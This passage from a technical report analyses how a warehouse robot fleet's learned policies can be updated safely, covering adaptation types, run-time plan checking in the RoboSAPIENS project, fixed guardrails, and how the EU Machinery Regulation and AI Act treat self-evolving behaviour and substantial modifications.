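The policy is the obvious entry. Those easier to miss include the warehouse robot's map, its camera calibration settings, perhaps a library of stored skills, the thresholds at which its monitors raise warnings, the grippers that technicians replace, and the instructions that remote staff follow, which someone can rewrite. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) attributes the need for adaptation to limits in a robot's knowledge, perception, actuation and capabilities, and to its mission and environment. Engineers can use these categories to look for entries they missed. Under actuation, for instance, they might remember the software that pushes a worn joint harder to keep it accurate, which also changes how hard the arm can hit someone.

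A language model can also suggest entries. In *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026), 16 practitioners tried a tool that proposes uncertainties from a robot's written requirements and lets engineers correct them. The practitioners rated its usefulness 3.75 out of 5 on average, but only half gave the model's answers one of the top two ratings. The study measured their opinions of the tool and did not test whether it found uncertainties they had missed.

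To decide whether a part affects safety, engineers can ask whether it could contribute to a hazard, or stop the robot from preventing one, by doing the wrong thing or acting at the wrong time. Even battery software can affect safety, because it could cut power while the arm is holding a box above someone's head.

Diemert and Weber use the term "adaptation model" for a description of the settings that may change and the constraints on them. The warehouse might let the base's top speed vary between 0.3 and 1.5 metres per second, but allow no more than 0.8 when the arm is extended. Every combination of settings within the bounds has to be safe, and so does switching between combinations. If the robot raises its speed limit a second before the arm has folded, it passes through a forbidden state on its way between two permitted ones.

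Bounds also keep testing manageable. Even ten settings with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Larsen, Ali and colleagues warn in *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations* that the number of possible adaptations can grow exponentially with the size of a new function.

### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber classify changes by their effect on the safety functions and on the safety case. They illustrate each type with a water heater, which is hazardous if the water flowing out stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds. A controller sets the heating power, and three numbers called gains determine how strongly it reacts to a difference between the actual and target temperatures. Separate software adjusts the gains so that the water reaches a newly raised target within 60 seconds.

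**Type 0** changes don't affect safety functions. Suppose an independent device measures the temperature of the water leaving the heater and, if it gets too hot, closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. Diemert and Weber call this device a safety monitor, but it is also a guardrail because it acts on what it measures. The managing software can then change the gains freely. Before the heater enters service, engineers must argue in the safety case that these changes can't interfere with the device and that the device works reliably. This argument doesn't change afterwards. A change can also be Type 0 without a separate guardrail. For example, a delivery robot's voice interface could learn a local accent as a Type 0 change if it ran on a computer and network with no connection to the motors.

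**Type I** changes do affect safety functions, but engineers have defined every option in advance and shown that it is safe throughout the operating domain. The heater might have ten sets of gains, with analysis and simulation showing that none lets the water stay above 90 °C for more than two seconds. In the safety case, engineers must argue that the software will use only those ten, that each is safe wherever the heater may operate, and that switching between them is safe. This argument is also fixed before deployment. There can even be infinitely many options, such as a continuous range of gains, as long as the evidence covers the whole range.

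**Type II** options are also defined in advance, but each is safe only under narrower conditions. The heater starts with cautious gains that suit a wide range of water supplies. Option 9 is much more aggressive and safe only when the incoming water is fast and colder than 2 °C. Before choosing this option, the software collects data for an extended period and confirms with high confidence that the supply meets those conditions. It then changes the gains and adds the new restriction, with the supporting data, to the safety case.

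As with Type I, the safety case must show in advance that the software uses only the defined options and switches between them safely, and that each option is safe under its stated conditions. While the heater runs, the safety case must also show that those conditions hold and address what happens if they stop holding. In their main text, Diemert and Weber accept violations that the system handles safely or that are sufficiently improbable, but in their summary they require violations to be safely handled or impossible. The looser wording is more practical, because almost any condition can be violated in a building full of people.

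Type II changes may only tighten the restrictions on where the system operates. Returning to the cautious gains when the water warms in summer loosens those restrictions, so it isn't a Type II change. It could be a Type I change if engineers have shown that the cautious gains are safe across the whole domain. An operator should therefore list the return as a separate change with its own evidence.

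**Type III** changes create options that nobody defined in advance. The heater's controller is now a neural network, and the managing software changes the network's weights and even its number of layers. There are too many possible networks to check beforehand, so the software tests each candidate in a set of simulated situations and installs it if it passes.

Before deployment, the safety case must argue that:

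- installing a new option is safe;
- the adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available at that stage;
- the run-time checking procedure is suitable, even if it has limitations;
- the software won't install an option that it has judged unsafe;
- the software detects and responds to changes in its safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether safety is getting worse.

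During operation, the software must add its evidence for each chosen option to the safety case and keep updating the case with data from the indicators. One indicator for the heater is the time the water spends above 85.5 °C, which is within 5% of the limit. If that time exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the software resets the controller. Diemert and Weber recommend a positive trust balance for Type III, since some uncertainty about each option will remain when the system installs it.

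The chance of a wrong approval grows if the software keeps trying candidates until one passes, as it does with repeated tests of updates. The operator should limit the number of attempts and keep some test situations out of the search.

Using machine learning doesn't by itself put a change in Type III. If learning only chooses among ten proven settings, a bad choice makes the heater slow but not dangerous. If it generates new settings, the safety of each one is uncertain. The types help identify missing evidence, but Diemert and Weber have illustrated them only with the water heater and acknowledge that some changes may fit none of them. The types also reflect how uncertain safety is, not how bad an accident would be, so the operator still needs the risk tolerance.

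### Four changes to the warehouse robot

A label reader that learns a new customer's barcodes could be Type 0, provided it runs on its own computer and sends out only a destination for each box. If it also estimated the box's weight for the arm, it would no longer qualify, because it would affect how the arm moves.

Choosing among five speed profiles is Type I if every profile, and every switch between them, meets the risk tolerance throughout the warehouse with people present. Here, "shown to be safe" can only mean meeting that tolerance, because engineers can prove much less about a crowded aisle than about a water heater.

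A faster profile for aisles that are closed at night is Type II. The robot needs evidence that the gates are shut and the aisle is empty, and a plan for what to do if someone opens a gate. If someone comes through a gate 6 metres from the nearest robot and walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they will reach it in 3.75 seconds if it is standing still, and sooner if it is driving towards the gate.

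Letting each robot adjust its own policy from the day's picks is a Type III change. Each robot would have to evaluate its new policy by itself, and 200 robots would soon be running 200 different policies, each needing its own evidence. The operator should forbid this near people for now but could allow it in a closed test cell.

The maker's retrained policies don't fit neatly into any type, because Diemert and Weber classify changes that a system makes on its own. Engineers can test a retrained policy before it moves a real robot, which is an advantage over Type III. But nobody defined the new network in advance, and no feasible amount of testing will show directly that its injury rate is below the tolerance. That leaves much the same uncertainty as Type III, so the operator should ask for similar evidence, including data from the field after release. The list for the fleet might look like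 this:

| Part | Permitted change | Type | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label reader | New barcodes and label formats | 0 | No connection to motion or safety functions |
| Speed profile | Any of five profiles, up to 1.5 m/s | I | Each profile and each switch tested with people present |
| Night mode | Faster driving in closed aisles | II | Gates shut, aisle empty, safe response if a gate opens |
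| On-robot learning | None near people; test cell only | III | Physical separation from people |
| Policy | New version from the maker, with the same inputs, action scale, maximum load and reach | Closest to III | Full test before approval, then field data |
| Scanners, speed limiter, emergency stop | None without a new safety assessment | Fixed | Existing evidence, rechecked when the policy changes |

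### How much uncertainty a robot can handle

Engineers also use "adaptive" to describe what a robot can cope with, which is separate from whether its changes are safe. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including adaptiveness. A Level 0 system works only in a controlled environment with no uncertainty or change. A Level 1 system reacts to one type of change with a few predefined responses, and a Level 2 system has several predefined responses for several known types. A Level 3 system also devises responses during operation, sometimes before a problem occurs, but only for a few foreseen types of change. Level 4 extends this to many foreseen types. A Level 5 system mostly acts ahead of a wide range of foreseen changes, reacts to several unforeseen ones, and learns to cope better over time.

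A water heater with ten preset options for changes in water flow and temperature would be at about Level 2, whether the options were safe everywhere (Type I) or only in cold, fast water (Type II). A voice interface that kept learning from unfamiliar speech might approach Level 5 and still be Type 0. A low level doesn't by itself make a robot safe, since a Level 0 robot would be dangerous in a busy warehouse.

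When it isn't clear which of two levels applies, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk. They had 16 people try the framework, and one found adaptiveness hard to rate because a system shows it only after it faces uncertainty in operation. Porter and colleagues replied that users should rate the system as its makers intend it to operate. A rating of 4 therefore describes what the makers intend, and the operator still has to test whether the robot can cope with conditions in the warehouse.

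The scale is most useful alongside the other dimensions, particularly the one for how fast and how much the environment changes. A participant in the same evaluation noted that the framework can reveal bad combinations, such as a rigidly specified system in a very dynamic setting. The warehouse could end up with that combination if the maker froze the policy for a year while customers kept changing their packaging.

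### Checking a plan before carrying it out

Many self-adaptive systems work in a loop known as MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Larsen and colleagues describe how it would work in a robot that takes laptops apart and meets a screw that won't come out. The robot observes that the screw hasn't moved (monitor), works out why (analyse), chooses another tool or a different force (plan), and tries again (execute). Every step uses a shared store of knowledge, where the robot records the result for next time. In this loop, "monitor" means collecting observations, whether or not anything is wrong.

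RoboSAPIENS, a three-year EU project that began in January 2024, adds a step called Legitimate between planning and execution and calls the resulting loop MAPLE-K. This step checks whether, under stated assumptions, the robot can still do its job safely with the new plan. The check uses a digital twin (a software replica of the robot), mathematical verification and, where necessary, experiments on the robot itself. In the project's ship example, a plan that fails the check goes back to planning. For a Type III change, the Legitimate step would do the run-time assessment that the safety case has to justify.

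The assumptions behind an approved plan can still be wrong. A simulation might show that a ship can safely zigzag to collect data on how it handles, but only if there is enough clear water around it. So the project adds a trustworthiness checker between the loop and the robot to test such assumptions as the plan takes effect. Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks when they describe the result, because a faulty sensor can feed the whole system wrong data.

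The extra check may be adequate for a robot that adapts occasionally but inadequate for one that adapts all day. Suppose each of the 200 warehouse robots adapted once per eight-hour shift, or 100,000 times a year across the fleet. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the check caught 95% of those, the fleet would still carry out five unsafe plans a year. Each might last a whole shift and produce many unsafe demands.

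### What the RoboSAPIENS use cases have shown

RoboSAPIENS has four industrial use cases, and the results so far mostly concern separate parts of the loop. The Danish Technological Institute's laptop-refurbishing robot relies on software that finds stickers and screws. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu, 2024) measured the uncertainty of six sticker-detection models on real and AI-generated images, because a wrong detection could lead the robot to damage a laptop's surface. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) searched for the smallest disturbances that make the screw detector fail, and engineers can add these to the detector's training data. Both studies cover what the robot sees but not whether its new plans are safe.

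In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to invent ways for people to obstruct a mobile robot for warehouses and offices, made by the Spanish company PAL Robotics. In simulation, these situations made the robot's behaviour vary more than those from a baseline method did, which helps reveal where it is unpredictable. The method can supply difficult cases for the Legitimate step, but at that time the loop was still only planned for PAL's robot.

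In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) used a digital twin that forecasts how a machine will move and flags forecasts that look unlike normal behaviour. They tested it on the project's ship case, a simulated ferry in wind, waves and currents, and on the mobile robot with added sensor noise. The method gave a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a normal one up to 98% of the time for the ferry and 96% for the robot. However, the robot's twin was confident about every forecast, both the 48.75% it classed as normal and the 51.25% it classed as abnormal. Isaku and colleagues regard this as possible overconfidence. That would be a problem for any system that calls in a person only when its confidence is low.

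*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025), another paper on ships, tests the loop by looking for routes that should force a vessel to adapt. When the paper appeared, the project was still at an early stage of building the loop into its robots.

The fourth case, at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Germany, comes closest to the warehouse. The institute's January 2026 press release, *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, reports that robots changed their strategy while working, with digital twins used to test changes first. The robot moves fast when nobody is near and slows to a limit that depends on which part of a person's body it is approaching. The release gives no injury, error or productivity figures, and presents the findings as a first step before more testing in real factories.

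*UAMTERS* (2026) bears most directly on the Legitimate step. It offers a way to measure how well a set of tests would detect faults in robot software that contains neural networks, which matters because passing weak tests is little evidence that a plan is safe. The project aims for validation up to technology readiness level 4, which means in a laboratory, according to *Robotic Safe Adaptation In unprecedented Situations* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service. None of these results gives the rate at which the Legitimate step approves unsafe plans, and an operator would need that number before relying on the step near people.

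### Separating the policy from the safety functions

The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to let the policy change and keep the safety functions fixed. Engineers can test a small speed limiter much more thoroughly than a large neural network, and the evidence that it works can remain valid through many policy changes. For this to work, an update must not be able to alter the limiter's settings, slow down its computer or replace its sensor data. If the limiter uses the policy's estimate of where people are, an error in that estimate can make both fail.

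A fixed part can also stop being adequate when a new policy takes the robot into new states. Suppose the limiter starts braking when the robot is 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. At 1.5 metres per second, with a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the robot stops in v²/2a, or 0.375 metres. Then a new policy has the robot carry heavier boxes held high, and it has to brake half as hard to avoid tipping over. The limiter still starts braking at 0.5 metres, as it did in its tests, but the robot now needs 0.75 metres to stop and hits the person at almost 0.9 metres per second.

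Engineers can handle this case by keeping the assumption fixed as well as the part. If they tested the limiter with boxes up to 10 kilograms held below shoulder height, a second fixed function can stop the robot from driving with a heavier or higher load. That is why the list above restricts the load and reach of new policies. This works for assumptions the robot can measure directly, but an assumption such as "people in this aisle can see the robot coming" is much harder to enforce. A new policy could break it just by taking corners more tightly.

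The same movement can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. An arm that reaches forward at moderate speed may be fine next to someone's forearm but not next to their face. Fraunhofer IFF's robot sets its speed according to the body part, so its safety depends on recognising body parts correctly. If it uses a learned model for this, that model may itself need updating when workers start wearing new hoods or helmets. A fixed rule could treat every approach as an approach to the face, but the robot would then be slow whenever anyone was nearby.

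Diemert and Weber acknowledge that an independent safety monitor may be infeasible for some systems, or may itself have to adapt, and give the delivery robot as an example. A guardrail that keeps that robot out of traffic has to detect where the sidewalk ends, which the robot itself couldn't do when the city painted the kerbs red. The water heater is much easier to guard because a thermometer can detect the danger, and closing the valve and cutting the power is always safe. A robot may have no action that is safe in every context. Larsen and colleagues mention that stopped robots could block an emergency exit, so a guardrail that always stops the robot could endanger people during a fire.

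The division is still a good default, but it should follow what engineers can specify and measure. Limits on speed, force, load and restricted areas belong in the fixed part. Functions that depend on recognising people, objects or intentions should go on the list of changeable parts, even if their purpose is safety, and should have their own versions and evidence. The operator should avoid updating them at the same time as the policy, because combined changes make a failure harder to trace. The fixed limits also need to be strict enough to prevent the worst injuries when recognition fails. In the warehouse, the arm will probably have to move more slowly near people than the policy could usually manage safely.

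## What laws and standards allow

A maker that has listed what its robot may change must also check whether the law permits those changes. For most robots in Europe, the main law will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It doesn't use the word "robot", as the legal scholar Mahler points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024). But almost every robot fits its definition of machinery, which is roughly an assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. The regulation doesn't cover motor vehicles, many household appliances, or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The research exception doesn't apply to a working warehouse that tries a new policy on ordinary robots.

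### Which rules apply, and from when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers AI in products. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the safety law for that product requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the original text, a robot with such a component would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the product safety law in full.

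The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a robot maker therefore needs, in principle, no separate assessment under the AI Act.

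Software in a robot can still be high-risk because of what people use it for. The AI Act lists sensitive uses, including some in employment. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software to machine makers, notes that the rules for these uses still apply to machinery. If the warehouse used its robots' cameras to rate staff for promotion, the rating software could be high-risk even if the rest of the robot was not.

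| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its limits on learning |
| From 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| From 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

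There may be a gap of about 18 months when new robots must meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning but not the additional AI requirements.

Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay there. If the warehouse bought 150 of its robots before that date and 50 after, identical machines would come under different laws. Certificates for designs that an outside body examined under the directive also stay valid until they expire, but a maker may need a supplementary certificate covering AI, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

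### Whether a robot may change itself

The Machinery Regulation lets robots go on learning after sale, but the maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour. Before selling the first warehouse robot, for example, the maker would have to consider whether a policy trained to pick faster might also learn to swing the arm through the aisle. The duty doesn't cover hazards that nobody could have foreseen, which account for much of the remaining uncertainty about an evolving robot.

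The regulation also limits what learning may do:

- The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor the people using it may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
- A self-evolving robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.

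The first limit is more workable if it is read as allowing a policy to learn as long as the policy can't alter or defeat the safety functions. Read literally, it would rule out almost any learning by a robot arm, because almost any change to the arm's policy *could* lead to a hazardous situation. A fixed speed limiter makes that much less likely, but even a guardrail that fails only once in 1,000 unsafe demands doesn't rule it out. Other parts of the regulation are less absolute: they require makers to eliminate hazards or, where that isn't possible, to minimise risks, and they allow for cases where the state of the art prevents a maker from meeting every objective in full. The regulation gives no maximum injury rate, so the maker still needs to set its own risk tolerance.

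Mahler questions how the limit on task and movement space will work. The customer often decides what a robot does and where, and both can change from week to week. A software update or a new gripper may also be meant to extend what the robot can do. Mahler expects future standards to settle how the limits can adapt. The warehouse robot's maker could set an outer boundary, such as a maximum load and reach and a list of permitted aisle types, and let the operator choose tasks within it.

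This general approach is defensible, since a ban on learning would discourage makers from fixing known faults. But it depends on a clear boundary between the policy and the safety functions, and that boundary also determines who has to assess the robot.

Most makers of machinery assess their own products. The regulation calls this a conformity assessment, meaning a process for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For six categories, however, an independent organisation known as a notified body must take part, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) explains. Four of these are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover:

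- separately sold safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour";
- machinery with embedded systems of that kind that nobody has put on the market separately, though only those systems need the outside assessment.

The maker can have the notified body examine a sample design, assess its whole quality system, or verify each machine. The Commission can require one of these assessments for another category of machinery by adding it to the list if it poses a serious inherent risk and existing ways of assessing that risk are uncertain because the technology is new.

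A learned policy that only picks boxes does not ensure a safety function. If separate scanners and a fixed limiter protect people, the maker can probably carry out its own assessment of the robot, however often the policy changes. The rules are less clear if the maker relies on the policy to steer around people. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A policy that rarely issues unsafe commands may simply cause little danger. But if the maker removed some scanners because the policy avoids people so well, the policy would be providing some of the protection those scanners provided, and a notified body should probably assess it.

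### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after they enter service, or it could also cover models that learned during training and have been frozen since. The broader reading covers many more systems, because most learned systems in machinery are frozen.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues for the broad reading because a frozen neural network still responds to situations its designers never specified, so it can be unpredictable in much the same way as one that is still learning. Intertek is a certification firm and would gain work if regulators agreed. But the regulation gives Intertek's argument some support. Mahler cites an introductory passage that gives "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and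 connectivity" as reasons for the stricter rules, and a frozen network can have all of these.

The wording favours the narrow reading. "Evolving" normally means changing over time, and the duty to assess a robot's "intended evolution" concerns how it will change after it is sold. The regulation also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every trained model counted as self-evolving, makers would need an outside assessment for any safety function that used machine learning, and the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing. Mahler likewise mostly discusses self-evolving behaviour as self-learning, in which a robot adjusts its behaviour through experience.

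The warehouse policy falls between the two cases. The maker retrains it, and it stays frozen between updates. On the narrow reading, this probably isn't *self*-evolving behaviour, because people decide when and how the policy changes. But if the maker set up software to collect the fleet's failures, train a new policy and release it without anyone's approval, the fleet would be changing its own behaviour, even though each version would still be frozen.

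The dispute matters most when a safety function depends on a frozen model. For example, the speed limiter might detect people with a neural network that the robot's maker has built into the robot. A notified body must assess the network on the broad reading, but the maker may be able to do so itself on the narrow one. In that case, the new AI requirements due by 2028 might not apply either, because they cover AI that counts as high-risk because outside assessment is compulsory.

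If a supplier sells the detector separately, it would probably need a notified body on either reading until more complete standards exist. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. (These are European standards that the EU has officially referenced for use with a law.) Participants at the European Commission meeting were concerned that existing standards covered the AI requirements only partly.

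The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could settle the question in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the group writing the guide had not yet fully approved the draft text on AI safety functions. The Commission's machinery experts approved four other chapters on 5 November. One covers control systems, but only the parts about outside interference and software logs, not the limits on learning. The Commission planned to publish the full guide by the end of the year. It won't be legally binding, so a court could still disagree with it.

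For now, a maker that uses a frozen network in a safety function should plan for an outside assessment. The narrow reading seems more natural, but if it is wrong, a maker that relied on it will have sold robots without the required assessment.

### Which changes need a new assessment

The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. A change made after sale counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

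- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it requires either new guards or protective devices that the existing safety controls must be modified to handle, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

An unplanned policy update that lets the warehouse robot carry heavier boxes held high is a substantial modification if the robot then needs a counterweight to keep from tipping over. It would not be one if the maker had planned for the heavier boxes and assessed them from the start.

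Whoever makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties. A warehouse operator that retrained a robot's policy on its own data could therefore become responsible for the whole robot, or for the affected machine if the robot is part of a larger installation. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on these duties if they modify a product in a way that *might* affect its compliance.

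The third condition leaves out some dangerous updates. Suppose a new policy takes corners faster and issues unsafe commands three times as often. If the maker can bring the risk back down by lowering the maximum speed in the existing limiter, the robot doesn't need a new guard or a counterweight, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification, even if nobody planned it. The maker must still correct, withdraw or recall the robots if it has reason to believe they no longer meet the safety requirements, and it must tell the authorities if they present a risk. National authorities can also order action against a dangerous machine even if it complies with the rules.

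Other EU rules define a substantial modification differently. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, compares several of them. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, a modification can be substantial if it changes a product's original performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and the level of risk rises. The faster cornering could meet that test, whether or not the fix involves a guard.

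Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

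The 2026 amendments list the provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation, including those on risk management, human oversight, robustness, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. This special rule isn't on the list, so a robot maker has to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own exemption for changes that the maker foresaw or planned. That exemption is available to any machine, whether or not it learns, but the regulation doesn't state how detailed a plan has to be.

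A maker has a stronger argument for treating later versions as planned if it specifies the inputs, action scale, load, reach and speed they may use, along with the tests each must pass. Writing only "we will release new policies" is weak because the maker has foreseen that updates will happen but not what they will do, and it must still assess the hazards of the intended evolution. Wider bounds give the maker more to assess before the first sale. CERRE describes a similar choice for providers under the AI Act. A broad first assessment costs more but reduces the need for later ones, and it affects how much work falls on the other companies that use or modify the system.

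Even with a plan, some changes are hard to classify. CERRE gives the example of a high-risk system that ranks job applicants. The employer might retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications, which are the same kind of data as before but could shift its accuracy for some groups. The employer might also adjust the scoring weights through a settings page, which changes the risk without changing the code. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model. Robots can have the same problems. If a robot arm's policy is built on someone else's vision-language-action model, a new version of that model could change the arm's behaviour across hundreds of tasks.

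CERRE wants official guidance to include examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as existing guidance on medical devices does. It also suggests classifying changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. Organisational changes could include new human oversight arrangements, such as different instructions for the warehouse's remote staff. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

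A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set ward alarm thresholds. The software's maker recalibrates the score under a change control plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. On its own, the update probably isn't substantial. But the same score now means something different, so the alarm system may miss patients it would once have caught. In the warehouse, a policy could stay within its plan and still produce unsafe demands that the guardrail handles badly. The plan should require testing the policy and guardrail together, even if neither needs a new legal assessment on its own.

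The EU's cybersecurity law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has its own definition of substantial modification. Under draft Commission guidance, the test for a software update is whether it opens new routes for an attack or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. An update that lets the fleet download skills from a new server might therefore count as a substantial modification even if the arm's movements stay the same. CERRE argues that the EU should align the definitions as far as possible so that makers don't have to assess the same update twice under different tests.

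### What makers must record and watch

The Machinery Regulation requires several kinds of record after sale. A robot must be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Its control system must be able to log uploaded versions of its safety software, and this log must remain available for five years after each upload. In self-evolving robots, safety software must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure these data are kept for one year.

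These records may not be enough to measure the rate of unsafe demands. The one-year rule covers the safety system's decisions, such as slowing the arm, but it doesn't clearly cover the policy's demands. The maker should log those too, with the policy version that produced them.

One year is also short compared with the average of 12.5 years between serious injuries at the fleet's risk tolerance. If a rare fault caused an injury, the records of earlier near misses from the same fault could already be gone. The regulation requires the logs only so that authorities can be shown that the machine complies, so a maker that wants to use the logs for research or to train new policies should check that it has another legal basis. Mahler points out that data protection law may also limit how long a company can keep personal data, such as images of identifiable workers.

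According to Mahler, a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery must be able to stop it, start it or move it to a safe state remotely. The machinery must also either stay within a specified zone or detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. The regulation doesn't specify how many people should supervise a fleet or when they should step in, so one person watching 200 robots might have the required controls but still react too late.

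The Machinery Regulation's current rules on monitoring products after sale are fairly general. Makers must test samples when the risks make this appropriate, and keep registers of complaints and recalls if necessary. The requirements due by 2028 should be more demanding, because they must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents. The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans for the AI Act, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Robot makers could use the template even though it is for a different law.

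### What technical standards cover

The Machinery Regulation sets goals and leaves many of the methods to standards. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Participants at the European Commission meeting were told that reviewers were checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation. The EU will limit the presumption where a standard doesn't cover a new requirement, such as one on AI safety. A robot could therefore meet a well-established standard for speed or braking and still lack accepted evidence about how it learns.

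Until the EU adopts AI standards for machinery, makers can use relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that a high-risk system meets the corresponding machinery requirements. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these, EN 18286, received its official reference on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, including after a product goes on sale, so it could help a maker organise its updates. But a maker with a well-run process can still approve a dangerous policy if its tests are weak.

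Other documents address the technical problem more directly. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 considers how machine learning affects the standard process for assessing machinery risks. According to IBF Solutions, the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on that process, includes the report's contents and addresses behaviour that an AI system develops unintentionally. A second report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes risk factors and methods for using AI in safety functions. Ladkin (2024) comments on that report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* and calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning systems in safety-critical uses.

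Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues warn in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that retraining a learned component may invalidate its safety case, and they propose "transfer assurance" for this situation. A legal exemption for planned changes lets the maker deal with this problem without repeating the formal assessment, but the problem remains.

The draft revision of ISO 12100 has also led to a dispute about robots and other machines that work close to people. At the Commission's meeting, France argued that the draft conflicts with the Machinery Regulation because it would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards aren't practical. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. A mobile robot that hands boxes to people can hardly work behind a fence, so the outcome could affect how much its maker can rely on sensors and speed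 limits.

### How the warehouse fleet's updates would be treated

Suppose the maker sells all 200 robots in the EU after 20 January 2027. Its original plan covers the label reader, the five speed profiles, the faster night mode and new policies within set limits on inputs, action scale, load and reach. The Machinery Regulation would probably apply to later changes as follows:

| Change | Likely treatment |
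|---|---|
| Label reader learns new barcodes | No new assessment, because safety is unaffected |
| Robots switch between the five speed profiles | Covered by the first assessment |
| New policy within the planned limits | No new formal assessment, but the maker needs evidence that the robot still complies |
| New policy for heavier boxes, outside the plan | New assessment if the robot needs extra measures for stability |
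| Retrained network for detecting people, built into the speed limiter | Notified body involved on the broad reading of "self-evolving"; perhaps not on the narrow one |

If the maker had left night mode out of its plan, it could still add the mode later. But the robots would need signals from the aisle gates so that they slowed down when someone came in. Connecting those signals would probably mean adding protective devices and modifying the safety controls to handle them. Together with the added risk from higher speeds, those changes would make night mode a substantial modification.

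The law might also allow each robot to adjust its own policy near people, if the maker had assessed the intended changes and the safety functions stayed fixed. The operator still has good reason to forbid this. With up to 200 different policies in use, the maker would have trouble showing that every robot still met the requirements.

For the maker's own updates, the plan should also limit the rate of unsafe demands. Suppose a new policy stays within the permitted load and reach but makes three unsafe demands per 10,000 hours instead of one. If the guardrail still fails once in 1,000 demands, the expected number of serious injuries rises from 0.08 to 0.24 a year. A plan that covered only load and reach might let the maker treat this as a planned change, even though the risk would be three times the fleet's tolerance.

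## Guardrails that limit what the robot can do

A planned update can be legal and still make the policy propose dangerous actions more often. Guardrails have to stop those actions. The simplest guardrails are an emergency stop and fixed limits on speed, force and distance. Evidence that these limits work can stay valid through many updates, but the limits make the robot less useful because they also block many harmless movements.

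### Fixed limits and what they cost

A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so slowing down makes a collision much less severe. A 200-kilogram robot has 225 joules at 1.5 metres per second but only 9 joules at 0.3. However, a 30-metre trip takes 100 seconds at the lower speed instead of 20.

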